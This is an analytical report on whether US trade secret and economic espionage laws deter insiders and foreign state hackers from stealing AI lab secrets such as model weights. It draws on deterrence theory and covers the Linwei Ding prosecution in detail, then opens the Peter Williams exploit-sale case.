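# Prosecution and trade secret law as deterrents against AI lab insiders and foreign state operators

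## The laws and how the threat of punishment is supposed to work

In the United States, stealing a company's trade secrets is a federal crime, and the company can also sue the thief. These laws protect AI companies, whose secrets include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief can copy the weights as a file and run the model elsewhere. The thief might be an insider or a state operator. Insiders are employees, contractors or others with authorised access to the company's systems. Some steal for their own profit, and others because a foreign state or its go-between recruited them. State operators are intelligence officers, soldiers or contract hackers who steal on a government's orders, usually from that government's own territory.

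The same statutes apply to an engineer in California and a foreign government officer in Shanghai, but American police can arrest only the engineer. Against the officer, prosecutors can usually do no more than obtain an indictment, a formal criminal charge that a grand jury can approve without the accused in custody.

### Two federal offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 (EEA) created two crimes, set out in adjacent sections of the federal criminal code (Title 18 of the U.S. Code). Both forbid knowingly taking a trade secret without authorisation or obtaining it by fraud; copying, downloading, uploading or sending it without authorisation; and receiving, buying or possessing it while knowing it was stolen. Attempts are also crimes, as are conspiracies once one member has acted to carry out the plan. An engineer who fails to get the files out of the building can therefore still go to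 prison, and so can the buyer.

The crimes require different kinds of intent. To prove theft of trade secrets under section 1832, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service that is traded, or meant to be traded, across state or national borders. Congress added "service" in 2012, which helps AI companies because many of them sell access to a model without distributing the software itself.

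Economic espionage under section 1831 requires that the defendant intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which the U.S. Code defines as any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. The offence does not require an economic benefit or an injured owner. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Zheng* (2024) that the foreign government need not have had any part in the theft.

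| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Largest fine, individual | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more |
| Largest fine, organisation | $10 million, or three times the secret's value to the organisation if that is more | $5 million, or three times the secret's value to the organisation if that is more |

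The "twice the gain or loss" figures come from the Congressional Research Service (2014), the research staff of the US Congress. For organisations, the secret's value includes the research costs that the thief avoided, so a firm that saved $400 million in research by stealing a model would face a maximum fine of three times that amount, or $1.2 billion.

These are maximums, and actual sentences can be far lower. Xiaoqing Zheng, the General Electric engineer in the Second Circuit's case, got 24 months for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Prosecutors often charge both economic espionage and trade secret theft over the same material. They brought seven counts of each against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over seven categories of AI secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (January 2026). The jury convicted Ding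 on all fourteen counts, but the case continued after the verdict.

Almost any kind of information, including code, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. It must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights can easily meet the first condition. The second condition gives a company a legal reason to guard its weights, because an owner who is careless with a secret may lose trade secret protection for it.

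Section 1837 applies both crimes to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone commits "an act in furtherance of the offense" inside the United States. A hacker in Shanghai who copies files from a server in Oregon very probably meets the second test. Working from abroad therefore gives state operators little legal defence, although it protects them from arrest in practice.

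### Hacking charges and civil suits

Prosecutors can bring a simpler charge against a thief who breaks in from outside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, people accused of stealing trade secrets can often also be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or under the wire fraud statute. An intrusion charge depends on whether the hacker had permission to be in the system. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the files were trade secrets or whom the hacker meant to benefit. The Justice Department's manual for its prosecutors has a category for hacking on behalf of a foreign government, and economic espionage is not among the charges in it. Hacking charges fit insiders less well, because their employer gave them access.

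The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) amended the criminal statute to let the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court, which Rowe (2019) says "effectively turned it into a civil statute." The owner can seek damages and an order against using the secret without having to persuade a prosecutor to act. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera*, another federal appeals court held that, under the DTSA, a single act in the United States can make a defendant liable for its conduct worldwide. Clifner (2026), in *Hyter-ritoriality*, argues that the court misread the statute by treating "offense" and "misappropriation" as the same thing. Either way, a civil judgment deters a company with American customers or bank accounts far more than it deters a foreign officer with neither.

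### The comparison a thief makes

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening a cost after it. The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its standard form. According to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, p the probability of suffering it, and U the satisfaction that a given sum brings. The expected satisfaction from offending is then

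EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf. If Y counts only the gain beyond what honest work would have brought, a would-be thief is deterred when the chance of punishment times the loss it would bring exceeds the expected gain.

Becker measured the severity of a prison term as lost earnings plus the value a person places on lost freedom and consumption. By this measure, the same term is a harsher punishment for a highly paid engineer than for somebody with poor job prospects. This is one reason to expect the threat of prison to deter AI company staff unusually well.

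The formula can also help decide whether to raise the probability of punishment (p) or its size (f). For a person indifferent to risk, a 10 per cent rise in either has the same effect. People who enjoy risk respond more to the probability, and cautious people respond more to the size. Criminals are commonly observed to respond more to the probability, which Becker took as a sign that they tend to like risk. An engineer with a mortgage and a career may well not, in which case long sentences should deter engineers more than they deter most offenders, though this is only a deduction from the model.

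Governments have financial reasons to prefer severe penalties. Halving the odds of conviction while doubling the sentence leaves the expected punishment, pf, unchanged and saves money on police and courts. Becker thought this explained why some states punished harshly but rarely. Legislatures can also raise maximum penalties while spending almost nothing. In 2013, for example, Congress raised the maximum individual fine for economic espionage from $500,000 to $5 million.

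### Certainty, severity and speed

Criminologists split the threat of punishment into certainty (how likely it is), severity (how harsh it is) and celerity (how quickly it comes). Most now consider certainty the strongest deterrent. In *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the research, Nagin narrows this to the certainty of being caught and says there is little evidence about the effect of what happens after that.

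Nagin bases this on studies of cases where the penalty changed and little else did. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicides. Young people in Florida did not noticeably commit less crime once they turned 18 and faced adult courts and sentences. But under California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious felony, people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that adding years to an already long sentence deters very little additional crime. A short sentence can still deter people if it is nearly certain to follow. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a brief spell in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines.

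The threat of punishment has a weaker overall effect than most people suppose, according to Tyler (2024) in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review written for an American defence research project. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk below roughly 30 per cent has little or no influence on behaviour. That figure comes from research on ordinary crime and may not hold for other offences, but a risk that high would be hard to achieve for a theft that can go unnoticed.

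Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, the newest synthesis, are more sceptical still about how much is known. They object that researchers usually study the certainty of punishment alone, although every real punishment also has a severity and a swiftness, and the three interact. Severity may have almost no effect while certainty is low, and some effect once certainty rises. They also want the calculation to include the rewards of obeying the law, which for an AI researcher would mean salary, shares and reputation.

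None of this evidence comes from people stealing trade secrets, and Mears and Stafford's *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory* (2025) notes that there is little research on deterring white-collar crime in general. Tyler writes that deterrence works on economically motivated crimes such as burglary and fails on crimes of passion, which is somewhat encouraging, since copying files for money takes planning. Nagin describes a less encouraging case from 1944, when German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply while fraud changed less, presumably because visible policing had never done much to prevent fraud.

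Research on company employees comes closer to the AI case. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, pooled studies of employees and found that sanctions affect whether they break security rules, especially when the breach is malicious. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, an analysis of 25 studies, found that punishments and rewards were only weakly linked to compliance. Both results could hold if most everyday breaches are careless, since people don't weigh the penalty for an act they haven't thought about. But many such studies rely on employees' accounts of their own behavior or of what they would do in a hypothetical situation, which is weak evidence about someone who already has a buyer for stolen secrets.

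Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into the chance of being caught, then of prosecution, conviction and punishment, each given the one before. Trade secret theft adds an earlier step, because the owner still has the files and may never notice that anyone copied them. Zheng's case shows how important this step can be. An FBI office in Cincinnati, while working on something else, learned that Zheng had given a talk at a university in Nanjing, and the bureau alerted General Electric. The company found more than 400 encrypted files on Zheng's work computer and installed monitoring software without telling him. About three weeks later, the software recorded Zheng hiding 40 files inside a picture of a sunrise and emailing it to a personal account.

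The hidden software caught Zheng but could not have deterred him, because he did not know about it. Tyler stresses that people respond to the risk they perceive, which can differ widely from the real one, so a company that wants to deter theft has to let its staff know that it is watching them.

The Justice Department's manual, quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution*, lists five things for prosecutors to weigh before bringing an EEA case: the scope of the crime, including any foreign government involvement; the economic injury; the type of secret; how well civil remedies would work; and the "potential deterrent value of the prosecution". Economic espionage is the strictest charge in the statute and also the hardest to bring, because it needs the personal approval of the Attorney General or one of three other senior officials, under a rule that FindLaw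 reproduces.

Experts disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters. Tyler ranks it above severity. Nagin considers even the theory ambiguous, since some people would rather get a punishment over with than wait for it. Trade secret cases are slow. FBI agents arrested Zheng less than a month after the sunrise email, but the trial began three and a half years later.

### An engineer in California and an officer in Shanghai

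In an example with invented numbers, an engineer at an AI company in California could sell a set of files for $2 million and has a 90 per cent chance of getting them out, so the expected gain is $1.8 million. Punishment would cost the engineer the equivalent of $8 million in lost earnings, legal fees and years in prison.

| Invented situation | Expected gain | Expected punishment | Does the engineer steal? |
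|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of punishment | $1.8 million | $0.8 million | Yes |
| Longer sentence, worth $10 million; chance still 10% | $1.8 million | $1.0 million | Yes |
| Original sentence; chance rises to 40% | $1.8 million | $3.2 million | No |
| Chance back to 10%; security cuts the odds of success to 20% | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Chance 40%, weak security, and a foreign service pays $5 million | $4.5 million | $3.2 million | Yes |

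A longer sentence doesn't change the would-be thief's decision here, but a higher chance of being caught does. Better security also changes it, even though the threat of punishment is as weak as it was at the start. This is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Nagin finds that police similarly prevent more crime as "sentinels", whose visible presence discourages offenders, than by making arrests afterwards. For a company, denial and the threat of punishment overlap, because a system that logs and limits large downloads makes theft both harder to complete and easier to trace.

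The $5 million offer distinguishes the recruited insider from the self-motivated one. Both can face the same punishment, but a state that wants the files badly enough can offer the recruit enough money to outweigh that threat.

Now suppose an officer in Shanghai is ordered to steal the same files by hacking. The files would save a state programme $500 million in research, but the officer's salary is the same either way. If there is a 5 per cent chance that American prosecutors will name the officer in an indictment, and the officer values the freedom to travel at $100,000, the expected loss is $5,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of arrest on a trip abroad, at a cost of $3 million, adds $3,000, which brings the expected loss from American prosecution to $8,000. Refusing the order carries an 80 per cent chance of losing a career and pension worth $200,000, an expected loss of $160,000.

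The officer obeys. The risk of arrest alone would change that decision only if the probability of arrest rose from 0.1 per cent to more than 5 per cent, and the officer can keep it close to zero by staying in their home country.

Different numbers could make the officer hesitate, but they would not solve the more basic problem, which is that the officer bears the risk while the state in Shanghai makes the decision and collects the gain. The engineer decides, collects the gain and risks prison. The state weighs $500 million against some diplomatic embarrassment and perhaps the cost of training a replacement, and the officer's lost holidays hardly count. To change the state's decision, a threat has to harm the state itself or make the theft fail.

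Loyalty probably also weakens the deterrent effect of American law on foreign state officers. Tyler finds that people obey rules more because they see the authority behind them as legitimate than because they fear punishment. For an officer, that authority is presumably whoever gives the orders, not an American court. Contract hackers are a less clear case because some can turn down a job and lose only the fee, which makes their position more like the engineer's.

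### What a legal case can do besides deter

Prosecutions and lawsuits can protect a company even if they deter no one. Prison physically removes an offender, which criminologists call incapacitation. Its value depends on how easily someone else can take the offender's place. Tyler cites an estimate that locking up criminals lowers the general crime rate by only about 6 per cent, largely because others step in, as new drug dealers do. An insider with rare access is harder to replace, and a conviction is likely to keep that person out of sensitive jobs long after release. A military hacking unit can assign another officer, and an indictment without an arrest leaves the first one free to continue hacking.

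A case can also disrupt an operation under way. Investigators may seize servers, close accounts or publish details of the hackers' methods so that other companies can block them. The hackers can rebuild, but that takes time and money. Public attribution, which means naming the people and the government behind a theft, works more slowly. It gives allies and victims evidence to act on and can help lay the basis for sanctions, which affect more than the accused individual.

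A U.S. court can order a rival company to stop using a stolen trade secret, and a company with business in the United States has good reason to comply, but the court cannot force a foreign government to delete its copy of a model's weights.

These effects make deterrence hard to measure. Nagin criticises early studies of imprisonment for failing to separate crimes prevented by fear of punishment from those prevented by locking offenders up, and for failing to establish the direction of causation between punishment and crime. Trade secret cases raise the same difficulty, with far fewer examples to study. If thefts stop after an indictment, the hackers may have been deterred, but they may also have lost their servers, moved to targets that nobody is watching, or been blocked by a victim's improved security.

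## Linwei Ding: a Google engineer convicted of theft and cleared of economic espionage

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google in California, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. He was looking for work in China when he began, and by late 2023 he was running a start-up there while still employed at Google. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, and in September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

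The secrets in the case described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run its models, rather than model weights. But Ding's position was much like that of staff at any American AI lab, because he had legitimate access to valuable files and lived where the FBI could arrest him.

### How the files left Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the computing systems in its data centres, including clustering, which means linking thousands of chips to train a single model together. He could read internal documents on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells, and on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designed for AI. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, Ding kept copious notes in the Notes app on his work laptop from his first day. Some were about a self-help book and others about confidential designs.

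In 2020 Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies over the next two years, with little result. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Ding spoke to Yuan in May. On 21 May he turned 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive folder. He did the same in June and July, which brought the total to nearly 600 documents, including 55 that prosecutors later called trade secrets. Rongshu offered him the job in June at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

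Google had software to catch this kind of copying. One system tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices. Another, WebProtect, checked for signs that a file belonged to Google, such as the author's identifier or the name of the internal folder it came from. Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app, exported the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the copying and pasting removed the information WebProtect relied on.

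Prosecutors told the jury that Ding had bypassed the monitoring this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). His lawyers said he was keeping notes to remember his own work. He had always taken notes like this, so the method alone is weak evidence of a plan, but it bypassed the software whether or not he intended it to.

Ding knew the documents were confidential. In August 2022, Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal website and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the rules covered the documents, but not what a person knew after leaving the job. He uploaded a second batch of secrets the following spring.

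News reports give different figures for how much Ding took, mainly because they count different things. The figure was more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported a final total of 1,255 documents, and prosecutors claimed trade secrets in only 105 of them.

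| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 66 files | Uploads that Google's security staff noticed in December 2023 |
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the first indictment, March 2024 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors said Ding uploaded |
| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 7 categories | The groups into which prosecutors sorted the secrets, with one theft count and one espionage count for each |

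Bloomberg Government reported more than 14,000 files, but that must be the number of pages. According to the first indictment, the uploads continued until 2 May 2023, but at trial prosecutors dated the theft of the secrets from May 2022 to April 2023.

### The start-up in China

Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, meeting investors for Rongshu while Google still employed him, according to prosecutors cited in Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that stay, and he and Yuan decided to build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They sought $5 million to $8 million, and in April 2023 they pitched to three large investment firms, all of which declined. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work.

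Prosecutors emphasized requests like that one in closing arguments, saying that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported. The timing helped show that he wanted the files for a business, but not that he had a government in mind, since the investors he was trying to impress that spring were venture capital firms.

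Ding left Rongshu at the end of April and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup programme that normally pays $300,000 for a 7 per cent stake. Prosecutors said he listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, with a Gmail address Ding had set up himself. When a MiraclePlus intern asked to speak by phone with the vice-president, Ding installed voice-changing software on his work laptop. The programme admitted him. He registered his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in October 2023, and in November MiraclePlus agreed to take its 7 per cent. At the programme's standard price, that valued the company at about $4.3 million.

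Most of the evidence about the Chinese state comes from that autumn. Ding told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus took part. He visited officials at a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing and signed an agreement with a university institute to apply for publicly sponsored research projects. At a presentation in Beijing in late November, he told investors that he had developed Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade" it for Chinese conditions. His slides listed state-owned firms among prospective customers.

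Around the start of December he also applied to a talent plan in Shanghai, one of the government schemes that encourage skilled people to move to China. The Justice Department quoted the application, in which he promised to help China reach computing power "on par with the international level". He had finished uploading Google's files more than six months before he applied.

### How Google found out

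Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal drive. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and take colleagues with him. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding was in China and had an intern swiping his badge at the California office so that he would seem to be at work there. His laptop's internet address would have shown that he was abroad, but Google did not compare it with the badge records.

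Ding told Fuller that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he apparently did it after signing the statement.

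Someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, exposed Ding in the last days of December by telling Google about the Beijing presentation. Within about an hour, Google cut off his network access. The next morning he came to the office on a guest badge and began deleting thousands of PDFs from his laptop, but Google stopped him by locking it remotely.

Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, two days before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. At about six the next morning, agents broke down his door and took his passport. If the tip had come ten days later, prosecutors might well have indicted him but been unable to bring him to trial.

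Testimony showed that Google's logs set off only one alarm in 19 months, and it concerned the wrong activity. Once staff knew what to look for, they used the same logs to reconstruct in great detail what Ding had done. The testimony therefore supports only in a narrow sense the claim in The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* that Google detected the theft. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific".

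### The charges and the verdict

FBI agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. In the Justice Department's announcement, the US attorney for northern California promised to aggressively pursue theft "by insiders like Ding", a message to other engineers as much as to him. In February 2025 a new indictment raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage.

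Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the case. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let all the charges go to trial.

The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. The defence argued in part that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, although a cartoon had one. Other information was already public in Google's patents. Any company that shares its designs widely among staff is open to this argument, and that may well include AI labs. The jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets, and still convicted on all seven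 categories.

Ding's lawyers also argued that he had done nothing with the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let a rival "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years. A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of the system from them. The theft conviction did not depend on how useful the documents were, because the offence covers unauthorised copying with the required intent, whether or not the thief profits.

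The jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Judge Chhabria ruled that Ding was not a flight risk and let him stay out of custody until sentencing.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

An American judge can acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict if no rational jury could have found the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. Ding's lawyers asked for this in February. The ruling depended on what he intended when he took the files.

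Before the trial, Chhabria had rejected Ding's arguments that section 1831 requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, and that it requires the thief to disclose the secrets. He found neither requirement in the text. He read "benefit" broadly, to include a reputational, strategic or tactical advantage for the foreign government. But he warned prosecutors that they would have to show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state, and said it seemed "dubious" that Ding had meant to do more than benefit himself through an opportunity the state was offering. The charges survived at that stage largely because an internal company memo described marketing the company's services to public universities and city governments.

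According to the trial evidence, Ding finished the uploads by about April 2023, but his known dealings with state bodies began around September. Prosecutors therefore had to show either that he already had the state in mind when he was uploading, or that he stole the secrets again later with the state in mind.

Prosecutors tried the first route at hearings in May and June 2026. One of them, Casey Boome, said a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022 and carried it out the next year. Boome argued that it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could believe Ding was already planning what he did only months later. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap". What is known of Ding's activities at the time seems to support Chhabria. In May 2022 Ding was a frustrated job applicant talking to a private start-up, and he did not leave that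 start-up to go out on his own until the following April.

The second route relied on the download to his own computer in December 2023, by which time Ding was certainly courting state-backed partners. Prosecutors called the uploads and the download two instances of the same crime. They had some support in the statute, which lists downloading among the forbidden acts. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the secrets, and said he did not see how moving them "to a different medium" could be another theft. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that he also said prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed that with a few sentences at trial.

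Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he reasoned that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give anyone in the government the secrets. At most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023. On this view, wanting to make money from a government is different from wanting to help it.

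That last step is easier to dispute than the one about dates. A state that buys a supercomputer gets something useful, and the seller presumably knows it. Section 1831 covers a thief who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria had accepted before trial that planned sales to public bodies could support the charge. But the gap between April and September would have defeated the economic espionage case even if he had defined "benefit" more broadly.

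The judge also called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent to benefit a foreign government. A self-motivated insider may well take the files first and look for a buyer afterwards. The more serious charge of economic espionage may then fail, even if a foreign intelligence service eventually buys the secrets.

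In June, however, Chhabria denied Ding both an acquittal and a new trial on the theft counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company Ding was forming, when he made the uploads. Earlier that month Chhabria had also rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, as Law360 noted.

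### Zheng and other tests of section 1831

The acquittal is consistent with *United States v. Zheng*, the Second Circuit's 2024 decision about the General Electric engineer. Chhabria agreed with that court that prosecutors need not prove government involvement in the theft. But they must prove what the thief intended or knew, and they could not do that for the months when Ding was copying.

The type of charge may also have mattered. Zheng was convicted of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, a charge that lets a jury consider the whole plan as it developed. Prosecutors charged Ding only with completed thefts, so they had to prove that he had the required intent when he committed particular acts of copying.

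Prosecutors in the same federal district have won a conviction under section 1831 before. After a four-day trial without a jury, a judge found Hao Zhang guilty of economic espionage over chip designs from two American companies, Avago and Skyworks, according to the Justice Department. Tianjin University, a Chinese state university, had backed Zhang's venture, so his link to the state was much closer than Ding's.

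More recent results there have been poor. In February 2024 a Chinese chipmaker accused of stealing designs from the American company Micron was acquitted of economic espionage, as Saunders reported. In July 2026 prosecutors abandoned a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three subsidiaries. They did so "with prejudice", meaning they cannot bring the charges again, a choice that Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* calls noteworthy in its own right. Ding's acquittal came five weeks later and undid what the FBI had celebrated in January as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

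### The sentence

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, during which Ding must obey conditions set by the court. The judge also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. The prison term and either fine are far below the maximum for each count, which is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

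The term may be a day short of a year because of immigration law. Ding is a Chinese citizen with a green card, which gives him permanent residence in the United States. A theft offence with a prison term of at least one year counts as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. A shorter term may keep him out of that category, although he could still be deported on other grounds. His career and family are in California, so the right to stay could matter more to him than several extra months in prison.

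Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published in October 2026. That month, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him. Prosecutors can also appeal the espionage acquittal, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. At the time of the ruling, they had not said whether they would.

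### Other chip and technology employees

Zheng's 24-month sentence was roughly double Ding's but far below the 15-year maximum for economic espionage. Ding might not have received a very long sentence even if his espionage convictions had stood.

Other engineers' sentences have ranged from time served to almost four years. Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files from an American company that did military work, received the longest. Gong got 46 months, a $100,000 fine and an order to pay $77,408 in restitution on a single count of theft of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors told the court that Gong had a long record of stealing technology to benefit China's military. They could argue this without an espionage conviction because a judge at sentencing may rely on facts proved to a lower standard than a jury needs to convict. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen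 sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reported that an Israeli citizen working in Arizona received time served in June 2026 after pleading guilty to a conspiracy to steal semiconductor design data.

An older case is closer to Ding's in some ways. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, stole trade secrets from Google as he left for Uber. Rosenblatt (2020), in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*, reported his 18-month sentence, which was one and a half times as long as Ding's. Levandowski never served it, because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. An engineer who followed both cases would have seen two people convicted of stealing Google's secrets and, by the autumn of 2026, one prison term of less than a year.

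### What a would-be thief might conclude

Days after the verdict, *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, said that "the law finally caught up" with Ding despite his efforts to flee. This view has considerable merit even after the acquittal. Agents searched his house the morning after Google called them. The theft convictions survived every challenge in the trial court, although nobody could show that he had used the files or passed them on. He lost his job at Google and is now a convicted felon. That should worry a self-motivated insider who thinks copying is harmless until a sale takes place.

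Other facts of the case make it look much less frightening to a would-be thief. The sentence came four years and three months after the first upload and two and a half years after the first indictment, and the term was short. A year in prison may seem an acceptable risk when compared with a founder's stake in a company worth several million dollars, at least to someone who plans to live in China anyway.

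The main weakness is probably detection, though, rather than the length of the sentence. The research that Nagin reviewed found that the chance of being caught deters people far more than extra years in prison do, and in this case detection nearly failed. Ding copied files for a year and kept his job for eight months after that. Google's own inquiry ended with him signing a form. After the outside tip, the case went largely as a prosecutor would hope up to the theft convictions, but a high conviction rate cannot make up for a low rate of detection. If companies noticed one theft in five and prosecutors then won 95 per cent of cases, a thief's overall risk of conviction would be 19 per cent, below the roughly 30 per cent at which, by the estimate Tyler cites, punishment begins to influence behaviour.

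Ding's messages are rare evidence of how someone who had already stolen saw the threat of prosecution. In the autumn of 2023, when a colleague praised their investor presentation, he replied, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." He saw the risk and responded by hiding his absence from the office, lying to the investigator and booking a one-way flight. The threat came too late to prevent the copying, and it gave him a reason to leave the country.

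It is harder to know whether he considered prison before he began. In an interview that the jury never heard, because FBI agents had not read him his rights, he said he had taken confidential notes only for his career and had understood "confidential" to mean confidential from competitors. That may have been an excuse, but he may also have thought he was only breaking a company rule. A longer sentence would not deter someone who believed that, because he would not be weighing the risk of prison. One prosecution also cannot show how many other engineers thought about copying files and decided against it, since they leave no court records.

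Ding was unusually easy to expose. He advertised his knowledge of Google's systems on a stage in Beijing, and someone who heard about it contacted Google. If an insider had sold the same documents privately and never looked for investors, Google might have had only 66 suspicious uploads and a signed promise.

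## Peter Williams: an insider who sold to a Russian broker, and sanctions on the buyers

Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, took eight software exploits from his employer between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Exploits are tools for breaking into computers and phones. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets in October 2025, and a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026.

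On the day Williams was sentenced, the US government imposed sanctions on the broker under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), a 2023 law that it had never used before. In October it used the same law against Ding's start-up and its investor.

### Eight contracts under a false name

Williams is an Australian who once worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. By 2016 he had joined a company that later became part of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits only to the US government and selected allies. It paid Williams more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, a Zero Day account by the journalist Kim Zetter that draws on court filings.

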